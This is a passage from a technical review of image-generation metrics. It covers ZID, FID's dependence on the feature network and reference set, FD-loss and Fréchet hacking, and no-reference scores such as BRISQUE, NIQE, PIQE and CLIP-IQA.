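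The sum is unusually high if the generated images have moved away from the real ones, because images in each set then resemble one another more than they would in a random mixture. If the generated images have bunched together, $U_g$ is high compared with $U_r$ and the difference is negative, while a positive difference means they are too spread out. ZID measures similarity in three ways, at broad and fine scales, which gives six numbers.

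To find out what values would be normal, the program randomly exchanges the labels "real" and "generated" and repeats the calculation. It combines the six numbers into one score, and the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the actual sets}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

The noise images that had better FID scores than photographs scored 17.2 on ZID, higher than in any of 499 shuffles. The real photographs scored 0.86, with a $p$-value of 0.328. Chen does not treat the noise result as a formal test, because the noise had been fitted to the reference set. ZID also did not show whether the noise varied too much or too little, because its measures of similarity gave conflicting results.

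The sign is more informative for ordinary generators. Chen varied DiT-XL/2's guidance, which controls how strongly the generator follows the requested class. The table shows the results for one ImageNet class with 500 images per set. The last column is negative when the images vary too little.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | ZID's signed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.410 | 0.731 | +44.7 |
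| 2 | 76.4 | 0.692 | 0.535 | −5.9 |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.812 | 0.342 | −71.5 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.772 | 0.111 | −128.3 |

The first and last settings have almost the same FID but opposite faults. At guidance 1, many images are unlike real ones, while at guidance 8 most look realistic but have little variety. An evaluator can also see this by reading precision and recall together, so ZID mainly adds the significance test, along with a single sign that is easier to read.

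Chen also compared ZID with twelve other methods on eight kinds of artificial change to CIFAR-10 features. With 200 images per set, ZID detected each kind at least 70% of the time, and no other method came close to doing so for all eight. But Density was better at detecting images far from the real ones, and FID was better at detecting missing classes. When two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were missing, FID detected the loss in 93% of trials and ZID in 85%.

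A significant ZID result is little help in judging how good a generator is. ZID found a significant difference between DiT-XL/2 images and real photographs in every comparison, even at the best guidance setting, with the lowest $p$-value that 499 shuffles allow. Its score also depends on the number of images, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

### Which of these scores can judge one image?

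FID and ZID give no value for a single image. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* divides the distance exactly among directions in feature space, which may help identify what is wrong but not which images cause the problem. The other scores start with a value for each image, although some of these values are more useful than others.

| Score | Value for one generated image |
|---|---|
| Precision | Yes or no: whether it lies inside any real image's sphere |
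| Density | The number of real images' spheres that contain it, divided by $k$ |
| Realism score | The radius of a real image's sphere divided by the distance to that real image, using the largest such ratio |
| Rarity score | The radius of the smallest real image's sphere that contains it |
| Chamfer-Fidelity | Its distance from the nearest real image |

Recall, coverage and Chamfer-Coverage score real images instead, so they can help find the kinds of picture a generator has missed.

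Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced the realism score because a yes-or-no answer cannot rank images. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023), which is about planning rather than images, makes the same point and also describes the rarity score. A high rarity score means an image lies where real examples are sparse, which may be a welcome sign of originality. An image outside every sphere has no rarity score.

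Measuring the distance to the nearest real example also predates Chamfer-Fidelity. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023) recommends it for judging individual engineering designs. When Vashist and colleagues sorted generated ImageNet pictures by this distance, those farther from their nearest photograph looked less realistic. They also report that, for every generator, the farthest pictures had cluttered compositions. A large distance may therefore indicate an unusual or complicated scene as well as a defective image.

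A small distance can be misleading too. An exact copy of a photograph in the reference set has a distance of zero, the best possible value, even if the user wanted something new. Because the distance adds up differences across all features, a serious fault that changes only a few may barely affect it, as in the test failed by all twelve scores that Räisä and colleagues examined.

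## How much does FID depend on the network and the reference images behind it?

FID compares generated images with real images that the evaluator chooses, and it detects only the differences that appear in Inception-v3's features. Changing either the network or the reference images can change which generator scores better, even with unlimited samples and a better distance formula.

### What a network trained on ImageNet leaves out

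Inception-v3 was trained to classify the object in a photograph. The correct label for a Labrador is the same in sunshine and in shade, and with sharp or slightly blurred fur. Training therefore tends to make the network less sensitive to these differences, although people notice them when judging an image.

Jia and colleagues put this in terms of mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If an image $x$ has quality $q$ and the network gives it the features $\varphi(x)$, then

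$$I(q;x) \;\ge\; I(q;\varphi(x)).$$

The network's features cannot contain more information about quality than the image itself, and training the network to name objects does little to make it keep that information. This limit applies to every network, so it doesn't show how much information any particular one loses.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined which parts of an image FID is most sensitive to. They computed the Inception-v3 feature statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more face, and calculated how strongly FID would respond to a change in each part of that face. The most sensitive regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the network classified the portraits by accessories such as bow ties, seat belts and academic caps, and the sensitive regions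 were where those objects would be. In pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the sensitive regions were mostly on the animal.

They then tested whether class information alone could lower the FID. They generated more faces than they needed and, without altering any image, discarded some until each predicted class contained as many generated faces as real ones. The table shows the Fréchet distance before and after this selection, using the features of four networks. The first two learned ImageNet's classes, SwAV learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

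| Features | Random selection | Matched classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 | −11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 | −8.5% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 | −0.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | −0.7% |

If the selection had really improved the set, the last two distances should also have fallen clearly. Choosing 50,000 images from 250,000 candidates specifically to lower the FID reduced it much further.

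The same thing can happen by accident. Some GANs use a network already trained on ImageNet to help separate real images from generated ones, which can train the generator to reproduce the features that FID measures. One such model, FastGAN, reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but human evaluators rated its images lower.

### Human judges and the DINOv2 distance

A year later, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgments on a much larger scale. They collected 100,000 images from each of 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at images one at a time, some generated and some from the training data, and said whether each was real or fake, giving 207,000 responses in all. Each generator's score was the human error rate, the share of wrong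 answers, which is higher when the generated images are more realistic.

Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, and on faces they did about as well as GANs. Yet GANs often had the lower FID. FID also rewards variety, which the participants could not see, but Stein and colleagues measured diversity separately and found that it did not explain the disagreement.

Changing the distance formula hardly helped, since the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance behind KID ranked the generators in nearly the same order for any given network. But Stein and colleagues report that the disagreement with human judges disappeared when they computed the Fréchet distance from the features of a different network, DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels. Its features responded to the structure of the whole picture as well as to the main objects. A newer classifier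 would not have been enough, because ConvNeXt, which is more modern than Inception-v3 and was trained on more classes, had the same narrow focus on single objects.

Later comparisons are less clear-cut. Jia and colleagues used several distances to rank ten sets of images from HPDv3, a collection of human preferences. The rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.648 for FID and 0.782 for the DINOv2 distance. It was only 0.491 for the same distance with CLIP features, so a newer network can also make the ranking worse.

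On a second benchmark, AGIQA, which covers six generators, they report 0.771 for FID and 0.657 for DINOv2. However, ranking the generators by the averages in the same table gives only about 0.26 and 0.31, so this result is poor evidence for either network.

### Generators trained on the distance itself

For most of FID's history, developers used it only to compare finished generators. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues showed in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* how to train a generator directly on the distance. Sample size had been the obstacle, because a training step handles only about 1,000 images, far too few for a usable FID.

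Their method, FD-loss, keeps running averages of the generated features over many steps and computes the distance from those averages. Each step adjusts the generator only through the newest 1,024 images. Training with the statistics of each small batch alone worsened a generator's FID on ImageNet from 3.31 to 3.84. Training with the running averages lowered it to 0.81, and three larger generators reached 0.72 after longer training. This training used no real images directly, only the mean and covariance of their features.

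ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 real photographs held out from the training set, has an FID of 1.68. By this measure, the generated images are closer to the training set than real photographs are. A score of 0.72 is also below the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues measured for photographs drawn from the training set itself, although differences in software may account for part of the gap. Training fits the generator to the reference statistics, while the mean and covariance of a sample of photographs vary by chance.

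People can still tell the generated images from real photographs. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same ImageNet class, and asked which grid looked more faithful. In 2,929 votes, participants preferred the trained generators to the same generators before that training, but they preferred the validation photographs to even the best generator, whose FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. The study did not include the versions with an FID of 0.72.

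### A ratio averaged over six networks

To look for differences that Inception-v3 misses, Yang and colleagues propose a score based on several networks. Raw distances from different networks are not comparable. The validation photographs are 1.68 from the training set with Inception features, 14.19 with DINOv2 and 0.04 with MAE, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. They therefore divide each distance by the one for the validation set:

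$$\mathrm{FDr}_\varphi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\varphi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\varphi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}.$$

The six-network ratio, FDr⁶, averages this quantity over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. The last two learned from images with text. Lower is better, and validation photographs score exactly 1.

Yang and colleagues then trained versions of the same small generator on different features. The table gives FID, the six-network ratio and, in the last column, the ratio for CLIP alone. None of these versions used CLIP in training.

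| Features used in training | FID | Six-network ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| *Validation photographs* | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

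Training on SigLIP features more than doubled the FID but cut the six-network ratio by more than half. By FID alone, this would have looked like a serious mistake. Yang and colleagues consider the objects in the SigLIP-trained version's images better formed than those in the Inception-trained version's. They judged this by looking at samples, because their human study did not compare the two.

Part of SigLIP's advantage comes from SigLIP being one of the six networks in the score. A fairer comparison uses only the four networks that neither version trained on. Their average ratio is 9.6 for the Inception-trained version and 6.7 for the SigLIP-trained one, so the advantage shrinks but remains. However, the Inception-trained version has better ratios for ConvNeXt and MAE.

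The average also gives some networks much more influence than others. For the original generator, SigLIP and CLIP have ratios of 31.0 and 23.3, while Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt are both just under 2. The two networks trained on images paired with text therefore supply two thirds of the total. The Fréchet distance is also a squared distance, so a ratio of 4 means only twice the unsquared distance from the training set.

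Yang and colleagues say that the ratio depends on the choice of networks, still compares only means and covariances, and should not replace human evaluation. They also suspect that generated images have imperfections that none of the six networks captures.

### Fréchet hacking

A generator trained on FID can exploit whatever the network misses. Yang and colleagues provoked this by raising the learning rate a hundredfold and optimising Inception-based scores. The resulting images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, but their FID was 2.09. In the same tests, SiT-XL/2, a good diffusion model, had a slightly worse FID of 2.12. The images' six-network ratio was much worse, at 50.66 compared with 8.44 for SiT-XL/2.

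Gao, Zhou and colleagues named the problem Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD* (August 2026) and gave a simpler demonstration. They left a generator unchanged and added a single noise pattern, optimised only to lower the FID, to all its images. The noise is plainly visible, yet it reduced the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Chen's noise images also came from an optimiser, but this result shows that a developer could lower the score of a real generator while making every picture worse.

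Hacking also developed in ordinary training with FD-loss. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, one generator appeared to improve steadily by FID, as its Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, but its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

Training on more networks helps but does not remove the incentive. Yang and colleagues' best generator, trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE, has a ratio of 0.35 for MAE, far better than that of real photographs. Its ratios for DINOv2 and CLIP, which it was not trained on, are 1.74 and 5.77.

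Gao and colleagues add a network that keeps learning features that make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible, while the generator is trained to reduce that distance, much as in a GAN. Multiplying all the features by $c$ multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$, so the network could increase the distance simply by producing bigger numbers. To prevent this, they rescale the features at each step so that those of the real images always have the same covariance. On two generators, the method lowered ratios averaged over three and six networks by 32 to 41% compared with FD-loss. It would be awkward to use as a common measure for comparing generators, because each one would be evaluated with a different network.

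### When better images have a worse FID

The choice of reference images can make FID misleading even if nobody trains on the score. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (October 2026) studies images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Increasing the sampling steps from 15 to 50 reduces numerical error in each image and improves its score on ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences, but the FID against the COCO photographs gets worse. Strengthening the guidance, so that images follow their captions more closely, also improves ImageReward and worsens FID, a pattern the study calls sign reversal.

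To find the cause, the study divides the Fréchet distance among directions in feature space. In the picture of one heap of sand reshaped into another, let $T(x)$ be the place where the grain at $x$ ends up. The share of the distance along a direction $w$ is the average squared distance that the grains travel in that direction:

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(w^{\mathsf T}(x - T(x)))^2\big],$$

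where $x$ follows the Gaussian fitted to the real features and $w$ has length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the shares along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. For example, suppose that the generated mean is off by 3 in one feature and by 4 in another, and nothing else differs. The distance is 25, of which the first feature contributes 9 and the second 16. Someone who instead chooses the direction of the shift itself finds all 25 there.

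A direction can contribute to the FID even if the two sets match perfectly along it. In the earlier example where only the correlation between two features differed, each feature contributes half of the FID because the grains have to move along both to undo the correlation.

The study chose the directions that contributed most to the FID. At 50 steps, the FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions contributed 24% of it. The next two contributed 3.8% and 2.5%. The top direction is almost exactly the line from the mean of the COCO photographs to the mean of the generated images.

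To interpret the top direction, the study used pairs of opposite descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject versus a cluttered scene. It used CLIP to find the COCO photographs closest to each description, then took the difference between the two groups' mean Inception features as the direction for that concept. A mixture of these directions matched the top direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, and simplicity of composition had by far the largest weight. The generated pictures tend to show one subject clearly and are less cluttered than COCO's photographs.

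As the number of steps rose, this direction accounted for 66% of the net increase in FID. The contribution of the leading 440 or so directions together rose by 162% of the net increase, and small improvements along the others cancelled the excess. The simplicity label is approximate, because the direction for simple composition by itself accounts for 39% of the increase. The 66% belongs to a direction associated with simplicity, and partly reflects whatever else that direction contains.

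The higher FID correctly shows that the extra steps move the generated images further from the COCO photographs, but it is misleading to read it as a loss of quality. The evidence that quality improved comes mostly from ImageReward, which is also a trained network with its own weaknesses. Still, the extra steps reduce the numerical error of each sample, which is hard to count as damage.

Using DINOv2 features would not have avoided the problem. The largest direction, which contributed 14% of the distance, was again related to simple composition, although the match was weaker (0.41).

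### The shape of the reference set

With other reference images, the same change can improve FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 steps against six reference sets, using prompts suited to each. They describe the geometry of each set with two numbers. The first is the mean log-density,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_{80}(x_i),$$

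where $d_{80}(x_i)$ is the distance from an image to its 80th nearest neighbour in feature space. Higher values mean that the images lie closer together. The second is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the images vary in. It would be 10 if ten directions had equal weight and the rest had none.

The last two columns of the table show how closely FID followed precision and recall as the number of steps changed. Each gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in FID that a linear fit on one of those scores accounts for.

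| Reference set | Mean log-density | Effective rank | FID with more steps | $R^2$ with precision | $R^2$ with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | −2.36 | 1,220 | Improves | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| FFHQ (faces) | −2.48 | 1,243 | Improves | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| MJHQ-30K (generated art and photos) | −2.74 | 1,341 | Nearly flat | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | Worsens | 0.676 | 0.833 |
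| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | Worsens | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K (captioned photos) | −2.80 | 1,341 | Worsens | 0.314 | 0.850 |

On the tightly clustered face sets, FID mainly followed precision. On the three varied photo collections, it followed recall more closely, so a change that improved individual images but reduced the variety of the set could worsen the score.

In a statistical model, density accounted for 70.7% of the differences in slope between the sets and effective rank for 66.1%. The pattern persisted when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID. With DINOv2 features, the figures rose to 82.7% for density and 83.7% for effective rank.

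These percentages come from only six reference sets, two of which contain faces and differ from the rest in many ways. MJHQ-30K fits poorly, since it is less dense than COCO or ImageNet but its FID hardly changed. The six comparisons also used different prompts, so both the generated images and the references varied.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* explains the results on the same six sets more directly. Extra steps moved the average generated image in a broadly similar direction every time, with cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.88. That direction led away from the photographs in COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet but towards the faces. The extra steps also brought small improvements in many minor directions on all six sets. For MJHQ-30K, these improvements roughly cancelled the shift in the average, so its FID stayed flat.

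Lee and Pak recommend either using a concentrated reference set such as FFHQ or reporting the two geometric numbers alongside FID. A set like FFHQ suits a face generator, but for a general-purpose model it would give a steadier score by testing only a small part of what the model does.

### Keep FID or replace the network?

FID's main advantage is that developers have reported it for nearly a decade. To score an old generator with a new distance, someone has to run that generator again. Yang and colleagues did this for their comparison, producing 50,000 images from each of the earlier models. This is practical only where the developers have released a working model.

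FID still detects gross failures. When Yang and colleagues forced a generator built for many steps to produce images in one, the results were unrecognisable, and both the FID of 292 and the six-network ratio of 215 made the problem obvious. The choice of network hardly matters for a developer checking whether a training run has collapsed.

The choice of network and reference images matters a great deal when comparing good generators. Yang and colleagues measured similar FIDs for two recent models, 1.53 for Drift-L and 1.56 for MAR-H, but their ratios across six networks were 10.92 and 5.61. On ImageNet, real photographs score 1.68, and people can still tell them from generated images, so small differences between FIDs below that value are weak evidence about realism.

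The DINOv2 distance is the best supported single replacement for FID, because Stein and colleagues checked it against many human judgments and the results on HPDv3 support the same conclusion. It would still compare only means and covariances and depend on the reference set, and it would favor generators that had learned from DINOv2.

Jia and colleagues propose a larger change. Their Codebook Histogram Distance converts each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, using a network that learned to rebuild images from such codes and so has a reason to preserve their appearance. It then compares how often each code occurs in the real and generated sets:

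$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\lVert \sqrt{h_r} - \sqrt{h_g}\right\rVert,$$

where $h_r$ and $h_g$ list the frequencies. A second term does the same for pairs of neighbouring codes, and the score is the average of the two. Its rank correlation with human ratings on HPDv3 was 0.867, higher than for FID or the DINOv2 distance, and it settled down with about 1,000 images. So far the evidence comes from its inventors, and the score has not faced a generator trained to exploit it.

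For now, it makes sense to keep FID for continuity with earlier results and to use other evidence when models have similar scores. A developer who has trained on one network's features, directly or through a helper network, should report a distance computed with a network that played no part in the training.

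## What do BRISQUE and similar scores measure in a single image?

BRISQUE can score a single image without a reference set because it relies on a regularity in ordinary photographs. After a simple correction for local brightness and contrast, the pixel values of very different scenes follow nearly the same bell curve. Vision researchers call such regularities natural scene statistics. Mittal and colleagues credit this one to Ruderman, who described it in 1994. They built BRISQUE on the hypothesis that damage to an image changes the curve in measurable ways.

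### From pixels to 36 numbers

BRISQUE ignores colour and works on luminance, the brightness $I$ of each pixel. It takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 7 by 7 square around the pixel, giving more weight to the centre, and computes

$$\hat I = \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + 1}.$$

A pixel with a value of 120, in a neighbourhood with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 19, has a normalized value of $(120 - 100)/(19 + 1) = 1.0$. The added 1 keeps the division stable in flat areas such as a plain sky, where the standard deviation is close to zero.

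In an undamaged photograph, these normalised values roughly follow a Gaussian. Damaged images need a more flexible curve, so BRISQUE fits a generalised Gaussian,

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta\,\Gamma(1/\alpha)}\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \beta = s\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(1/\alpha)}{\Gamma(3/\alpha)}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of all the normalised values and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The shape $\alpha$ is 2 for an ordinary Gaussian. At $\alpha = 1$ the curve is a Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails: 1.4% of its values lie more than three standard deviations from the centre, against 0.27% for a Gaussian. The fitted $\alpha$ and $s^2$ are the first two features.

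BRISQUE then multiplies each normalised value by that of a neighbour, in four directions: across, down and along the two diagonals. Neighbours with values of 1.0 and 0.8 give a product of 0.8, and neighbours with 1.0 and −0.8 give −0.8. A positive product means that both pixels are brighter than their surroundings or both are darker. The positive and negative products can spread by different amounts, so the fitted curve has a separate width on each side:

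$$f(x) = \frac{\nu}{(\beta_l + \beta_r)\,\Gamma(1/\nu)} \times \begin{cases} \exp\!\big(-(-x/\beta_l)^{\nu}\big) & x < 0,\\[2pt] \exp\!\big(-(x/\beta_r)^{\nu}\big) & x \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

Each direction contributes four features: the shape $\nu$, the variance on each side and the mean. The four directions give 16 features, or 18 with the first two. BRISQUE repeats the procedure on a half-size copy of the image, for a total of 36.

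The neighbour products alone predict human ratings almost as well as the full set of features. Mittal and colleagues compared predictions with human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.830 for the single-pixel features alone, 0.930 for the neighbour products alone and 0.940 for the two together.

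### How noise, blur and compression change the curves

White noise thins the tails of the single-pixel curve. It also weakens the relation between neighbouring pixels, because independent noise pushes two adjacent pixels in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction.

Blur makes the curve more like a Laplacian, probably because the formula adds 1 to the local standard deviation before dividing by it. In a blurred area with little detail left, a pixel might differ from its local mean by 0.2 where the standard deviation is also 0.2, which gives a normalised value of $0.2/1.2 = 0.17$. Pixels along strong edges still get values around 1, so the curve has a tall peak at zero and relatively long tails.

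JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. *No Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment*, a page from the Laboratory for Image & Video Engineering, the Texas group behind BRISQUE, describes the result as an edge every 8 pixels. Strong compression also removes fine detail inside the blocks. As with blur, the flattened interiors should produce many values near zero, with larger ones along the block boundaries.

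These changes are distinct enough for a classifier to identify the type of damage from the 36 features. It was right for 100% of images with white noise, 96.7% with blur and 88.9% with JPEG compression. It did worse on JPEG 2000 compression and simulated transmission errors, at about 83% each. It often confused these two, which is unsurprising because the images with transmission errors had first gone through JPEG 2000 compression.

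### What a BRISQUE score means

The last step converts the 36 features to one number using support vector regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions of many variables. Mittal and colleagues trained it on the LIVE database, which contains 779 damaged versions of 29 photographs. Each damaged version has a difference score, which is how much worse viewers rated it than the original. A BRISQUE score therefore estimates how far viewers would mark an image down if it were a photograph with one of LIVE's five kinds of damage.

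On LIVE photographs held out from training, BRISQUE had a rank correlation of 0.940, higher than SSIM's 0.913, even though SSIM uses the original image for comparison. Mittal and colleagues then tested the LIVE-trained score on another database, TID2008, and got 0.896. But they included only the four of TID2008's 17 kinds of damage that were also in BRISQUE's training data. They also left out the one artificial picture, because BRISQUE is designed for natural images.

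Mittal and colleagues call an image "natural" if an optical camera captured it and no computer has artificially processed it. Their example of an artificial picture is undamaged but does not follow the bell curve, so a clean drawing can get a poor BRISQUE score. They also warn that images made with other kinds of radiation may have different statistics, so BRISQUE scores of CT and MRI scans call for caution. A photorealistic generated image is not natural by this definition either. Its score is informative only to the extent that the generator reproduces camera statistics and its faults resemble camera faults.

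### NIQE and its stored Gaussian

Human ratings are expensive, and no database can include every kind of damage. In *Blind Image Quality Assessment without Training on Human Opinion Scores*, Mittal, Soundararajan and colleagues tested how much accuracy a quality score loses without training on them. They scored images by comparing their local statistics with those of undamaged photographs, and the scores reached a rank correlation of 0.811 with human ratings on the LIVE database. Adding examples of the expected kinds of damage, still without training on ratings, raised the correlation to 0.886.

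NIQE, from the same laboratory, uses neither ratings nor damaged images. It divides an image into patches, computes BRISQUE's kind of features for each one and fits a single Gaussian to the results. The program already contains a Gaussian fitted to patches of undamaged photographs, so the user needs no reference set. With $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ for the mean and covariance of the stored Gaussian, and $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ for those of the test image, the score is

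$$\mathrm{NIQE} = \sqrt{(\mu_n - \mu_t)^{\mathsf T}\left(\frac{\Sigma_n + \Sigma_t}{2}\right)^{-1}(\mu_n - \mu_t)}.$$

A lower NIQE score is better. Like FID, NIQE compares two fitted Gaussians, but it fits the generated-side Gaussian to patches of one image instead of to a set of images.

The two formulas also treat covariance differently. In the earlier example with one feature, the means were 3 and 5, the standard deviations 2 and 1, and the FID 5. NIQE's formula gives $2/\sqrt{2.5} = 1.26$. If the means were equal, the FID would still be 1 because the spreads differ, but the NIQE distance would be zero. Raising the standard deviation of the test patches to 3, with the original means unchanged, lowers the NIQE distance to 0.78, which counts as better quality. An image that is sharp in some places and ruined in others could therefore get a better score than it should.

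In *A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator*, Zhang, Zhang and Bovik (2015) also saw a weakness in fitting one Gaussian to the whole image, because it loses local information. Their variant, IL-NIQE, scores each patch separately and averages the results. It also adds features for colour, gradients and texture at several scales and orientations. These extra features were essential, because scoring the patches separately with NIQE's original features made the results worse.

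Human judgement affects even these scores because people choose the undamaged photographs. For IL-NIQE, four volunteers collected 400 pictures of people, plants, animals and man-made objects. Only the 90 that at least five of seven observers considered very good were kept.

Scores made without human ratings, such as NIQE and IL-NIQE, depend less on the damage in a training set. When Zhang and colleagues trained the rating-based scores on only 10% of a database, NIQE and especially IL-NIQE outperformed them on the rest. But none of the scores they tested, with or without ratings, handled changes in overall brightness, contrast or colour saturation well.

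The normalisation explains much of this for BRISQUE and NIQE. Adding 10 to every pixel also adds 10 to every local mean, so $\hat I$ stays the same unless pixels reach the limits of the scale. Halving the contrast barely changes the result, turning the earlier $20/20$ into $10/10.5 = 0.95$. Colour saturation hardly affects a score that uses only luminance, and the widely used BasicSR package accepts only a grey or luminance image for NIQE. IL-NIQE does include colour, so its failure must have another explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features are unsuited to these changes, but they also question the human ratings.

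### PIQE and its map of damaged blocks

PIQE needs no training images. In *Blind image quality evaluation using perception based features*, Venkatanath, Praneeth and colleagues (2015) designed it to use only the parts of an image that people are likely to notice. It starts with the same normalised values as BRISQUE and divides the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Blocks whose values vary by more than a threshold count as active. PIQE then uses fixed rules to sort the active blocks into those with noise, those with blocking or other sudden distortions, and those without damage. The final score is an average of block scores and ranges from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

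MathWorks' *piqe*, the documentation for a commercial implementation, reports scores of 24.8 for a photograph of a lighthouse, 72.4 for a version with added noise and 85.7 for a blurred version. The program labels scores up to 20 "excellent" and those above 80 "bad". These labels come from experiments on LIVE, so they depend on an existing database even though PIQE's calculation involves no training.

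Unlike BRISQUE, PIQE maps where an image is distorted. This is useful for generated images, whose artefacts are often confined to one region. However, PIQE ignores inactive blocks, which have little variation in brightness, so a patch of skin that a generator has smoothed almost flat may not worsen the image's score.

### An upside-down negative gets the same score

BRISQUE's features stay the same under some changes that any viewer would notice. Turning an image upside down leaves the same pixels next to one another, so the products in each of the four directions are the same. Turning it into a photographic negative reverses the sign of every normalised value. For example, the pixel with a value of 120 becomes 135 and its local mean becomes 155, so $\hat I$ changes from 1.0 to −1.0. This does not affect the fit of the generalised Gaussian, which is symmetric, or the products of neighbouring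 values, because both signs reverse. A portrait and its upside-down negative therefore have the same 36 features, apart from rounding.

BRISQUE loses the number of fingers on a hand in the same way. Each product uses an area of at most 8 by 8 pixels, or roughly 16 by 16 in the original when BRISQUE works at half size. In a large picture, a single finger may be wider than that. BRISQUE also pools the values from the whole image before it fits the curves, which discards their positions. The features describe how often certain local contrasts occur, but not which edges belong to the same hand. Enlarging the window doesn't help. When Mittal and colleagues widened it from 9 to 17 pixels, the rank correlation with ratings fell from 0.939 to 0.921.

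The effect of one extra finger is easy to bound. Suppose it covers 1% of the image. If $h$ is the histogram of normalised values before the change, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the histograms within the altered region, the new histogram is

$$h' = h + 0.01\,(h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}),$$

ignoring a thin border where the windows overlap the change. At most 1% of the values can move. If the sixth finger has ordinary skin texture and ordinary edges, $h_{\text{new}}$ will be close to the histogram of the rest of the hand, and the score may move slightly in either direction.

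BRISQUE is little better at detecting a smeared finger of the same size. If the normalised values have a variance of 0.8 in the rest of the image but only 0.2 in the smear, the overall variance falls from 0.800 to 0.794. Blur over the whole picture would change it far more. BRISQUE is therefore suited to damage that affects much of an image, and it can miss a small artefact even if it is obvious. IL-NIQE resizes every image to 504 pixels square and cuts it into 36 patches, so a ruined patch contributes one thirty-sixth of the average.

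The same applies to an invented lesion whose grain and edges match the surrounding tissue. Blau and Michaeli count BRISQUE and NIQE among measures of deviation from natural image statistics, and a lesion in an image can have entirely natural texture even if the patient has no such lesion.

### Scores learned by neural networks

Most newer no-reference scores use neural networks, which can use structures larger than an 8-pixel square. MUSIQ, from 2021, is a transformer, a network that relates all parts of its input to one another. It processes patches of the image at several sizes and predicts the average rating people would give. Its scores are on the same scale as the ratings in its training data, and higher is better.

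CLIP-IQA (2023) uses CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions. In its basic form, it needs no quality ratings and compares an image with two opposite descriptions, "Good photo." and "Bad photo." With cosine similarities $c_+$ and $c_-$, the score is

$$\frac{e^{100c_+}}{e^{100c_+} + e^{100c_-}},$$

where 100 is CLIP's usual scaling factor. Similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 give 0.73. This number is a relative preference between two phrases and not a 73% probability that a person would like the image. A second version, CLIP-IQA+, replaces the fixed phrases with ones that it learns from human ratings.

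Q-Align uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Training converts each photograph's average rating into one of five words, from "bad" to "excellent". To score a new image, Q-Align averages the words' values, from 1 for "bad" to 5 for "excellent", weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. If "excellent" has a probability of 0.1, "good" 0.6, "fair" 0.2 and "poor" 0.1, the score is 3.7. Training therefore loses some detail, because photographs rated 3.5 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 would both become "good". DeQA-Score (2025) keeps more of this detail by training on a distribution of ratings over the five words.

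Later models write an assessment before giving a score. Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favours those with better ratings or rankings. In 2026, Zoom-IQA added a tool for enlarging parts of the image, and *Q-DeepSight* (2026) alternates between written analysis and closer inspection.

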